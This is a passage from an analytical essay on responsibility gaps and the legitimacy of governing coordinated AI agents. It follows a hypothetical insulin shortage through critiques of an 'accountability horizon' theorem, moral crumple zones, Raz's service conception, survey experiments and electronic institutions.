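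Champagne replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody, because assigning responsibility is good for discouraging harm, so being unable to assign it must be bad. But this argument depends on what counts as a gap. The philosophy paper *Responsibility Gaps* defines one as a shortfall between the responsibility that leading theories can attribute and the amount that robust intuitions demand. By that definition, every gap is at least an apparent problem, but Königs could answer that a blameless accident is not a gap, because intuition doesn't demand that anyone be blamed for it.

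A more serious weakness in the comparison with bridges is that engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. In the insulin case, there may be no settled practice on whether an ordering agent should treat essential medicines differently from shampoo.

Königs is persuasive about blame. The patient gains little if a court blames someone when no one was at fault. But the patient also wants an explanation and €300,000, and the next town wants someone to notice the loop on the second day. The threat of blame for carelessness does not achieve this, because it gives each firm a reason to run its own system properly but gives no firm much reason to study how its system interacts with the other two.

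### A theorem about loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that responsibility can run out. They model a group of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether anyone could divide the responsibility for an outcome into shares for the individual members. They require the division to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: a member can have a share only if its action had some causal effect on the outcome.
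2. The foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed its foresight. They define foresight as the probability of that kind of outcome, given the member's action and what the member knew at the time. A member who could see a 30% chance of a shortage can bear at most 30% of the responsibility for it.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to mean anything.
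4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

They then measure each AI agent's autonomy in two ways, on a scale from 0 to 1. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of its human supervisor's. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if knowing the supervisor's beliefs reveals nothing about the agent's. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy.

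The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one human and one AI agent, where each member's action affects the next member and eventually affects the first again. Let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member's foresight can exceed 1 − A. Predicting the outcome requires predicting the AI agents' behaviour, and at least a fraction A of that behaviour comes from their own choices, based on beliefs that nobody else can observe. The same limit applies to the AI agents, because each depends on how the others respond.

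For a loop with n members, the proof runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share in them.
2. Each member's foresight is at most 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, so is its share.
3. All n members together can therefore bear at most n(1 − A).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if n(1 − A) is less than 1, which is the same as saying that A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

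Tibebu and Shemtaga call 1 − 1/n the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The proof doesn't depend on non-vacuity, which matters only if the required minimum share is large.

The insulin loop consists of the ordering agent, the allocation agent and the carrier's planner. Suppose that each agent scores 0.9 on both measures. Their compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.67. Each member of the loop can then bear at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of the responsibility. The three together can bear at most 0.57, which leaves 0.43 that nobody can bear. If compensation were divided by these shares, nobody would owe the patient €129,000 of the €300,000 loss. The planner is the only human in the loop, so a human would bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility. The model has no rule for passing an AI agent's share on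 to the firm that operates the agent.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays above the threshold. Transparency helps only if it makes the agents less autonomous, in the sense that humans share more of the agents' beliefs. Otherwise society must either leave some responsibility unallocated or stop requiring that shares of it follow causation and foresight. Designers can also avoid the feedback loop. If officials review an AI system's output and nothing they do feeds back to it in the same round of decisions, the theorem does not apply, whatever the level of autonomy.

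The paper includes worked examples with invented figures. In one, human traders and trading agents form a system in which A is 0.621, just under the threshold for a loop of three. Raising A to 0.700 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unallocated. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real deployment, and Tibebu and Shemtaga name doing so as the most useful next step.

### What the theorem depends on

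The conclusion follows by simple arithmetic from the limit on each share, which comes from the foreseeability bound. That bound is a strange rule. Someone who fires a rifle across a busy footpath for fun, with a 5% chance of hitting a walker, is fully responsible if the bullet kills one, rather than 5% responsible with the other 95% missing. Negligence law likewise does not cap damages at the probability of the harm, and strict liability and vicarious liability can make a party pay for a harm it could not have foreseen.

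Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound by citing proportional causation, the idea that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns past events. If a factory probably caused 40% of the cancers in a town, a court might make it pay 40% of the damages, whatever anyone predicted when the factory opened. They also cite the principle that "ought implies can". This is a good reason not to blame people for what they could not have avoided, but it does not show that responsibility should shrink in proportion to the odds.

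The bound causes problems even when no machines are involved. Suppose three workers lift a heavy load together, each knowing there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of dropping it. They drop it and injure someone. Each worker's foresight was 0.01, so together they can bear at most 0.03 of the responsibility, and 0.97 is left over. If the axioms were right, people could not be held accountable for ordinary rare accidents, yet courts regularly deal with such cases.

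This conflicts with another of the paper's results, that a workable division always exists below the threshold. To construct one, Tibebu and Shemtaga give each member a share in proportion to its foresight. Each of the three workers would get one third, which is about 33 times what the bound allows. The construction works only if the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that it must, and appeal to NESS, a legal test of causation under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But an act can pass that test no matter how unlikely the harm seemed beforehand.

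Tibebu and Shemtaga's own illustrations happen to avoid the difficulty. One has 100 agents, each with a foresight of 0.01, which adds up to 1. With three such agents the total would be 0.03, as with the workers. They also ran experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found that the leftover responsibility was zero below the threshold and positive above it in every relevant case. But they calculated the leftover from n(1 − A), which is the most foresight the members could have, not the amount they do have, so the experiments could not have revealed the problem. They do say that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency.

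The inference from high autonomy to low foresight is also doubtful. If an outcome happens nine times in ten, someone who knows nothing about the agents involved can predict it with 90% accuracy. Unpredictable agents therefore don't guarantee low foresight, and the limit of 1 − A can fail for common outcomes.

The theorem also implies that adding participants reduces the shortfall in responsibility. With A at 0.81, a loop of three leaves 0.43 unallocated, but a loop of six leaves nothing, because 6 × 0.19 is 1.14. Adding three more companies to the insulin loop would thus remove the shortfall. In Thompson's problem, by contrast, involving more people made responsibility harder to locate.

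The model also doesn't describe the insulin case very well. The score of 0.9 for executive autonomy means that an agent nearly always does things its supervisor would not approve. The two agents in the story followed their instructions, and a manager shown any single order would probably have approved it, so their true score would be close to 0 and the theorem would present no obstacle. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that feedback in the loop dies down, but in the insulin loop each round makes the next one worse. Their first step also leaves out everyone outside the loop, including the managers, who plainly affected what happened by telling one agent to avoid spoilage and the other to follow recent orders.

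Still, the theorem is useful to someone who thinks that blame should be proportional to foresight. On that assumption, the blame for a harm often won't add up to the whole of it, which is not a contradiction. Königs could reject completeness. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version, in which the shares need only add up to some fraction g, and the threshold becomes 1 − g/n. If allocating half the responsibility were enough, the threshold for three members would rise to 0.83, and the insulin loop, at 0.81, would pass. The proof is therefore a reason to expect that blame will sometimes fall short of the whole harm, but it gives no reason to expect a similar gap in accountability.

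### Responsibility as a decision

Some responsibility is a fact that an investigator can discover, such as who skipped a safety check, and no legislature can change it. Other responsibility exists because a rule created it, as when a captain is responsible for a ship or an employer pays for an employee's mistake. If responsibility can come from a rule, the leftover 0.43 is unassigned rather than lost, and it stays that way until someone with the necessary authority assigns it.

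A legislature could, for example, assign the remaining 0.43 to the wholesaler. If each agent's share passes to its operator, the wholesaler's share would rise from 0.19 to 0.62, the pharmacy chain and the carrier would have 0.19 each, and the total would be 1. This breaks only the foreseeability bound, because the wholesaler did contribute to the shortage. Tibebu and Shemtaga's own example, in which the share goes to a human overseer whose actions had no effect on the outcome, is less attractive because it also breaks attributability.

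The rule would give the patient someone to claim from and give the wholesaler a reason to look for loops before they hurt anyone. It would not make the wholesaler 62% to blame. The culpability gap would remain, which may be the right result if nobody did wrong.

Thompson's solution to the problem of many hands is to have institutions assign responsibility. After a disaster, an independent investigation should separate individuals' mistakes from defects in how the organisation works. The organisation should then designate particular people to monitor its structure and, when necessary, change it or recommend changes. If the same defect causes another failure, everyone will know whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to it. Thompson doesn't think it is enough to add this duty to existing jobs, because the people who knew about a defect were often not the people with the power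 to fix it. The pharmacist who saw the empty shelf and the managers who set the agents' instructions were in much the same position. Thompson therefore proposes creating new offices, while admitting that this increases the number of people involved.

Assigning responsibility for the future still depends on finding out what individuals did in the past. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding blaming individuals and attributing the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination". Nobody could tell from that explanation which jobs to redesign. In the insulin case, a report that blamed "poor coordination" would be just as unhelpful. Investigators would need to establish who chose the allocation rule, who could have set a minimum stock level, and what each of them knew.

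Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", or relying on legal rules alone. A new liability rule may compensate victims but leave the people who design and run the systems as inattentive as before. If the wholesaler only bought insurance and paid the patient, another town could run out of insulin the following month. An assigned duty therefore has to include monitoring the system, explaining what it did and stepping in when it fails, as well as paying compensation.

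### The moral crumple zone

An institution can assign responsibility to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Blaming this person protects the system and the company behind it, as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside in a crash. The person blamed is usually the human nearest to the machine, who may have had little control over what it did.

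A fatal crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault for looking away from the road for long stretches, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a machine that nearly always worked and to react within seconds when it didn't.

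The carrier's planner would be the most likely crumple zone in the insulin case, because the planner is the only human in the loop and merging the delivery runs is the only step that looks like a personal decision. Requiring a human to approve every merged run would make matters worse if the planner were given no information about stock levels, because the planner would then be approving decisions they could not judge.

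Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also warns against looking for a human scapegoat, since there may be no traceable connection between an agent's decision and any particular person. Burgess proposes the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives an input is responsible for acting on it because they are free to refuse it. The owner of an AI agent is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. This works for a chain, where somebody is last, but in the insulin loop every firm is downstream of the others, so the principle makes all three responsible and gives no reason to choose among them.

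Burgess also places the final responsibility for using a chain of services on the end user, who has usually agreed to the terms and conditions, but admits that people often do so "with only half a thought". A consumer whose shopping agent joins a harmful loop could therefore be answerable for companies they have never heard of. This is another crumple zone, which a contract can create as easily as a statute can.

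What would make an assignment fair? Three considerations seem to matter most.

The first is control. The holder should be able to prevent the harm, or at least reduce it, without unreasonable effort or expense. The holder need not already have this power, because the rule that creates the duty can also grant it. Thompson says that people with assigned responsibilities need the independence and the information to fulfil them. To guarantee the insulin supply, the wholesaler needs the carrier's delivery times, the right to order an emergency run, and permission to override its own agent's allocation.

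Benefit matters because it seems unfair for one party to keep the savings from automation and another to bear its accidents. The pharmacy chain saves money when less stock spoils, while the planner earns the same salary however many runs the carrier merges.

The holder should also be able to insure against the loss or spread it across many customers. Statistical foresight, which Matthias dismissed, is valuable here. A wholesaler that supplies hundreds of shops cannot predict which town will run short, but it can estimate how often shortages will occur and include the cost in its prices, which a patient or a planner facing a single loss of €300,000 cannot do.

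By these standards it would be wrong to assign the duty to the planner, who has little control, no share in the savings and no realistic way to insure. The patient is an even worse choice, but bears the loss if nobody assigns it to anyone else. The pharmacy chain and the wholesaler are both reasonable candidates, because the chain can see the empty shelf and change its agent's instructions, and the wholesaler can compare demand across the region and move stock. The software providers are possible candidates too, because they can build in protection against feedback and spread the cost over many customers, though they may not know that anyone is using their agents to supply insulin.

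The wholesaler is probably the best choice if it receives the extra powers and can recover part of any payment from a firm that added to the loss. Otherwise, the pharmacy chain has the better claim to be in control. Reasonable people could weigh these points differently, so the rule-maker has discretion. If the three firms settled the matter by contract, the duty might go to the one with the least bargaining power, and the town would have no say in the decision.

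## The view that only human public authority can make machine coordination legitimate

The pharmacy chain, the wholesaler and the carrier could sign a contract that settles who pays when the town runs out of insulin. But the townspeople would have had no part in writing it, and some political theorists think that matters even if the terms are fair. In their view, software that allocates scarce medicine is governing people, and this is legitimate only if a human institution answers for it to the people it affects.

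The argument has five steps:

1. Machine-coordinated systems exercise power over people who never agreed to it.
2. Such power is legitimate only if it answers to those people.
3. Only a party that people can address, and that can give reasons and bear consequences, is able to answer.
4. AI systems are not such parties.
5. Human bodies must therefore answer for machine-coordinated systems.

The conclusion is only that the bodies must be human. Showing that they must also be public and democratic takes a further argument.

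### Whether coordinating machines have power over people

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires. Lazar measures it by degree, scope and concentration. The wholesaler's allocation agent affects only a small part of the patient's life, so the scope of its power is narrow. But the degree is high, because a patient can die without insulin, and the power is concentrated if one wholesaler supplies hundreds of shops.

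The agent may not hold this power. Lazar regards a program that merely applies preset rules as a tool of the people who installed it. A system probably exercises power in its own right if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already meet these conditions. The allocation agent applies a rule that the wholesaler's managers chose and could change, so the power over the town belongs to the wholesaler rather than the agent.

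The loop that runs through all three firms is harder to classify. Lazar uses the word "power" only for agents and treats lasting patterns of roles and incentives as social structures, which can shape people's lives without anyone directing them. The loop looks more like a structure than an agent. If so, it has no power over the town in Lazar's sense, however much harm it does, and the argument would not cover the unplanned coordination that courts find hardest to deal with.

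Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, hold that the accumulated effects of a system's decisions need to be visible and correctable before the system can count as legitimate. Their example is a welfare system in which every claimant can appeal, yet thousands of decisions together put one group at a disadvantage. Nobody intended this disadvantage, and no single appeal can correct it.

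Any of the three firms could break the loop that empties the town's shelves, and each saves money by leaving its own part alone. It is therefore reasonable to say that the firms together have power over the town, even though none of them set out to use it. This is why it can make sense to call the pattern illegitimate, though nobody would say that of a drought that emptied the shelves, since nobody controls a drought.

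The patient never agreed to any of this. The argument is weaker for a trader who sends an agent into an online marketplace, because the trader has at least accepted the marketplace's rules.

### Government by no one

Lazar thinks power is open to objection even when its holder uses it well. It can restrict people's freedom, it places some people above others who ought to be their equals, and it can prevent a community from shaping its own life. To answer these objections, Lazar proposes three standards, which concern what the power is for, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it. In the insulin case, it matters whether recent orders are a fair basis for dividing the stock, whether the town can find out why its share fell and challenge the decision, and whether a wholesaler is entitled to choose the rule at all.

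The philosopher John Danaher makes a related argument about government in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

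Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf is free, so books may sit next to kitchenware. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but none of them could find anything without the software, which plots their route. People could likewise know the purpose of a public decision without understanding how it was reached, especially since new algorithms are usually built on older ones by other programmers. The result comes from the interaction of all these algorithms, and even someone able to untangle it would need a great deal of time.

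The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls the outcome "governance by no one", meaning that people live under rules for which they can find no recognisable author, no reasons they can follow and no one able to reconsider a decision. Hannah Arendt had similarly criticised bureaucracy as rule by nobody. The problem comes partly from the software's complexity and partly from companies that keep its workings secret, but the effect on the people subject to the rules is much the same.

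Abiri draws on David Beetham, who judged the legitimacy of power by whether it follows established rules, whether its holders can justify those rules, and whether the people under it have consented. The insulin loop breaks no rule. But nobody has justified it to the town, because nobody knew it existed, and nobody has asked for the town's consent.

A critic could reply that only results matter. If automated allocation leaves fewer people without insulin than human planners did, perhaps it needs no other defence. Danaher rejects the pure form of this position because it would allow officials to treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. Danaher also rejects the opposite extreme, that a respectful procedure would justify a disastrous result. Better outcomes may justify some loss of participation, and Danaher thinks it would be a mistake simply to block the algorithms.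 Lazar similarly allows that great benefits might outweigh the objections to power without removing them.

Neither philosopher fully supports the claim that power is legitimate only if it answers to the people under it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that power has to answer to people when it can do them serious harm and they cannot easily escape it. A shopper who dislikes one supermarket's automated prices can go to another, but the insulin patient has no such choice.

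*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) makes a different objection to Danaher. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the rulers' obligations. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so standards devised for human rulers apply to them with less force. This might be convincing if the algorithm had installed itself, but a firm or a health authority installed it, and they do have obligations. The objection therefore gives people a reason to direct their demands at the installer instead of the machine, as the original argument was already leading them to do.

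### Why logs and explanations are not enough

An allocation agent can produce a log, and a language model can write a fluent account of why a town's share fell. Engin and colleagues call this answerability and distinguish it from accountability, which they think requires a human agent or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. They argue that a machine's explanation leaves nobody responsible for the decision, and they don't claim that humans have better judgement.

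They also don't think a second AI system can supply what is missing. If one system reviews another, someone still has to answer for the reviewer, and adding a third system would only postpone the problem. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Virgílio Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They observe that the usual proposal for controlling agents is more software, such as automated systems of identity, registration and licensing, and they worry that each added layer leaves less room for human decisions. They accept automated tools but want people to lead the audits. Others would let machines run such institutions, as the next section discusses.

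Almeida and colleagues also want people to record the goals they give their agents, so that investigators can trace responsibility. This would help only a little in the insulin case, because investigators would learn that one agent was told to avoid spoilage and the other to follow recent orders, and both goals look harmless.

For some decisions Engin and colleagues ask for more than a human who answers afterwards. Their Non-Delegable Core consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that no one can specify in advance. Here, they argue, a human must be present in the act of deciding. They consider three objections:

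- Humans wrote the rules that the machine applies, so its decisions are already human ones. They answer that these are precisely the decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules beforehand.
- An AI overseer could check the decisions. They answer that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person.
- Machines can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They concede this but answer that it improves the decisions without identifying who is accountable for them.

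These replies are good reasons for having an accountable human somewhere, but they do not show that the human must take part in each decision. Engin and colleagues themselves describe the traditional arrangement in which a minister answers to parliament for every decision made under the minister's authority, though no minister saw more than a tiny fraction of those decisions. If a minister can answer for the work of a thousand clerks, it is not obvious why a minister could not answer for the work of an allocation agent.

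One possible difference is that the clerks could object to an order or warn someone, and they were answerable themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, is an example of what can happen without them. The government gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful. Engin and colleagues recount that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Having human ministers in office throughout did not protect the recipients in time, although the commission that eventually obtained the answers was also a human institution.

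Engin and colleagues are more persuasive about harm that builds up across many decisions. They require continuous monitoring by an institution that can see the whole pattern and has the power to correct it, but not a human in every decision. The town had no such monitoring. A clerk approving each allocation would have missed the harm, because each figure looked reasonable on its own.

The claim that AI systems cannot be the accountable party is supported by less argument. Engin and colleagues say that authorisation is "structurally a human relationship", which comes close to assuming what they need to prove. A better, practical reason is that an AI system currently has no money of its own to pay the patient and no office from which a forum could dismiss it, and an operator that loses one copy can start another. The section on legal personhood covers whether the law could change this by making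 AI systems bear sanctions.

### Raz's theory and the reliable machine

The most serious challenge to this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, better than they would by relying on their own judgement. They need not have chosen the authority. Tony Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that they need not understand its reasoning either, as long as they can assess its track record.

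Suppose pharmacists order insulin on their own judgement, and the nervous ones hoard. In a typical year, 12 shops in 100 run out. If they all accept the quantities set by an agent that can see stock across the region, only 3 in 100 do. Every pharmacist already has reason to keep patients supplied and to leave enough for other towns. They do both better by following the agent, so on Raz's theory it may have authority over them. They should then treat its figure as final instead of weighing it against their own guesses. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, but the size of an insulin order is hardly one of them.

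Raz also thought that only some kinds of thing can claim authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) divides his conditions into material and normative ones. The material conditions are that an authority can communicate its directives, and that people can tell what a directive requires without reweighing the underlying reasons. Software meets these easily, since anyone can understand "order 18 boxes". The normative conditions include being able to know moral reasons and act on them. A critic would say that an allocation agent lacks this ability. A defender could answer that the pharmacists need only reliable results, whether or not the agent understands why insulin matters.

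If Raz is right, a machine could have legitimate authority without being able to answer to anyone. David Estlund, whose work Rost discusses, would object that knowing best does not give anyone the right to be in charge. A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to command it. This is a good objection to a machine that claims general authority over people's lives, but it is weaker in the case of the pharmacists, who have a job to do and share a problem none of them can solve alone.

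A bigger difficulty is checking the track record. Anyone can count pharmacies that have run out of insulin, but other results are much harder to check. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes an algorithm that predicts a defendant will be rearrested, after which the judge keeps the defendant in detention, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The paper also notes that patients reasonably trust doctors without watching every decision, partly because they have the same interests, which may not be true of a patient and a wholesaler's software. Rost adds that if machines become far more capable than people, people may lose the ability to judge how well the machines perform, and then Raz's condition would fail.

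Coordination among machines creates a further problem for track records, because an agent's good record is evidence of how it works with the agents it has encountered so far. The wholesaler's agent might work well for years with one ordering agent, then cause shortages when the pharmacy chain installs another. Engin and colleagues argue more generally that the same software in a new setting is effectively a different system to govern.

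Raz's theory also works best when everyone gains from following the same directive. If the agent reduces shortages overall but always assigns the remaining ones to the same remote town, the people there may reasonably ask whose reasons it serves. They have some reason to care about other towns, but a strong reason to want their own supply. Buchanan and Keohane draw the same distinction between the rule of the road and the rules of world trade.

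Another objection draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power never harms them. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By this standard, even a reliable machine dominates the pharmacists unless they can effectively challenge it.

Raz's theory nevertheless gives good reason to doubt that every legitimate authority must answer to the people under it. A machine with a strong and checkable record could have limited authority on a technical matter. But someone other than the wholesaler has to keep the record honestly, notice when conditions change and withdraw the agent if it starts to fail. A human body would therefore have a role even under Raz's theory, though its job might be closer to an auditor's than a parliament's.

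### Payments and routes that people already accept

Millions of people let software approve their payments and choose their route to work, and few ask who authorised it. This seems to count against the idea that automated systems need the backing of a public body.

Defenders of the argument reply that such systems do operate under human institutions, which people notice only when something goes wrong. In Britain, a customer whose bank wrongly refuses a payment can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. A navigation app that sends heavy traffic through a village supports the argument less well, because the villagers may have no way to challenge the app, though they can ask the council to restrict the road.

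The reply does not prove that people accept these systems because of the bodies behind them. Many customers have probably never thought about an ombudsman. People used LIBOR for years even though neither submitting rates nor administering the benchmark was a regulated activity. Convenience and habit may explain much of the acceptance, and some people have no alternative. The bodies matter more to whether the systems are rightful, since without them a customer with a justified complaint would have nowhere to take it.

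### Survey experiments on human involvement

Researchers have tested whether people find automated decisions more acceptable when humans take part. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight such choices, between systems that varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and whether applicants were offered an explanation, an appeal, a human alternative from the start or an independent audit for bias.

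| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI screening or advice | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

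The applicants therefore valued having a human decide about as much as cutting the error rate by two thirds. Any change in the value they placed on appeals between the lowest and highest error rates was smaller than five points. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more as mistakes became more common. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value such procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect, but they note other explanations. For example, applicants might trust appeals less when a system makes many errors.

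These choices were hypothetical, and people can prefer one system to another without believing it legitimate. The survey measured belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring separately, and it averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, while willingness to apply to employers that use AI hiring averaged 3.24. About 8% of respondents doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, which is another reason not to assume that people who use a system accept it.

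Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked more directly who should answer for AI decisions, and to whom. They gave 978 people in China a fictional case in which a government used AI to make social welfare decisions. They varied whether the AI system, its developers or the officials operating it had to give the account, and whether political leaders, experts or citizens received it. Respondents found it more legitimate for humans to answer than for the AI system, and preferred the officials to the developers. They also preferred citizens to leaders and experts as the recipients of the account. These findings fit the argument well, although the case involved one government system rather than agents from several firms.

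Finnish experiments on automated decisions in child protection, reported in *Algorithmic governance* (2025), support the same conclusion. They involved 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. Human discretion and transparency both raised perceived legitimacy, and the effect was larger among the administrators, who might favour a role for people like themselves.

Human involvement does not always make a decision seem more reasonable. People in China who judged mistaken quarantine orders under the country's COVID-19 Health Code system were less likely to call an order reasonable if officials had taken part than if the system had acted alone. Respondents may have suspected the officials of arbitrariness, or expected a human to catch the error.

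All this evidence concerns legitimacy in the descriptive sense, so it cannot settle whether a system is rightful. It also concerns single systems that make decisions about individuals. When machines react to one another, the safeguard that people find most reassuring may not be the one that protects them. The American job seekers put a human decision-maker near the top of the table and an independent audit at the bottom, but in the insulin case the carrier's planner was already in the loop and noticed nothing. Someone examining all three firms' records would have had a much better chance of noticing the problem.

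### A company, a trade body or the state

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is a political statement of the view, but the view requires more than human control. The three firms' human managers could have switched off their agents on any of the nine days, and the town still needed someone who could make them explain why they had not.

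A company can set up its own body to review its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary. But they improve only how a company uses its power and do not justify its having that power.

Lazar gives the example of phone apps that could warn people during the COVID-19 pandemic if they had been near an infected person. The apps worked properly only through a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple controlled. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy by keeping no central record of contacts, which also meant that the apps could not support human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance between privacy and public health, but objects that the choice belonged to democratic health authorities.

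Engin and colleagues conclude that legitimacy requires a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity, and that the state is the only existing body with all three. A platform is ultimately accountable to its shareholders, however skilled or well-meaning the people running it are. States often lack the technical ability to govern AI, but they can develop it, while a company has no way to become accountable to an electorate.

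This is a good argument against leaving the insulin to the wholesaler, but a less convincing one for involving the state in every case. Much coordination concerns matters such as message formats, which a trade body can handle because nearly everyone affected is a member or can leave. Abiri also accepts intermediate forms, including industry codes supervised by a regulator and professional orders with public duties. Abiri cares whether people recognise the body as entitled to make rules for them, can follow its reasons and can obtain an impartial review of a decision.

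Recognition alone is a weak test, however. Abiri cites research in China in which respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it took legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. A trade body with an impressive rulebook might win acceptance in the same way, even if the people it affects have no influence over it. Beetham's tests of justification and consent are therefore needed as well.

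Public bodies can be unelected, as central banks, courts and regulators are. Rost explains that delegating power to them works because a legislature or electorate can monitor them, judge their performance and take back their powers. A medicines regulator could be accountable for the insulin supply under the same conditions. It would need authority over the carrier as well as the two firms that handle medicines, and a procedure that lets a patient or pharmacist require it to investigate.

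Borders complicate this. Engin and colleagues point out that even within the United Kingdom, Scotland and Wales run their own health services while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices, so the government that answers for a service may not control the rules for its software. If the wholesaler also supplied shops in another country, patients there could not vote for the legislature that supervises the regulator. Buchanan and Keohane faced the same problem with global institutions. Because the conditions for worldwide democracy do not exist, they based legitimacy instead on the continuing consent of democratic states, together with standards of conduct and openness that outsiders can check. A joint body of two national regulators could meet such a standard, but patients in a country without a democratic government would have nobody to consent for them.

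## The view that machines can run the institutions that govern them

Even a regulator with authority over all three firms in the insulin case would probably wait for a complaint, ask each firm for its records and then try to match the three sets of logs. By then the shortage might be over. A program that could read the firms' records as they appeared might have detected the town's shrinking deliveries within a day or two.

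Some computer scientists want to build the institution into the system it governs, because human oversight bodies are slow and usually look at a sample of events after the harm has happened. Software inside the system can check every order and message against the rules, and can enforce them before the next transaction. In the more modest proposals, people write the rules and software enforces them. In the more ambitious ones, AI agents also make the rules, judge breaches and decide when the rules should change.

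### From electronic institutions to Ostrom's principles

The idea is older than language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the "social laws" of the 1990s, constraints that designers imposed on groups of agents to stop them from interfering with one another. Researchers then developed electronic institutions, software environments that define roles, the messages each role may send and the steps that can follow. The program ISLANDER (2002) let designers draw such rules as diagrams, and another program, AMELI (2004), enforced them while the agents interacted.

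An electronic institution can prevent a forbidden action, as when an auction program ignores bids that arrive after the close, or it can penalise the action afterwards. Neither method depends on how the agents work internally, so agents from different firms can take part.

For the content of the rules, many researchers turned to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system without exhausting it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists the eight design principles that she found behind lasting arrangements:

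1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local needs and conditions.
3. People affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the breach is.
6. Disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves.
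8. Larger systems have several layers of governance, one inside another.

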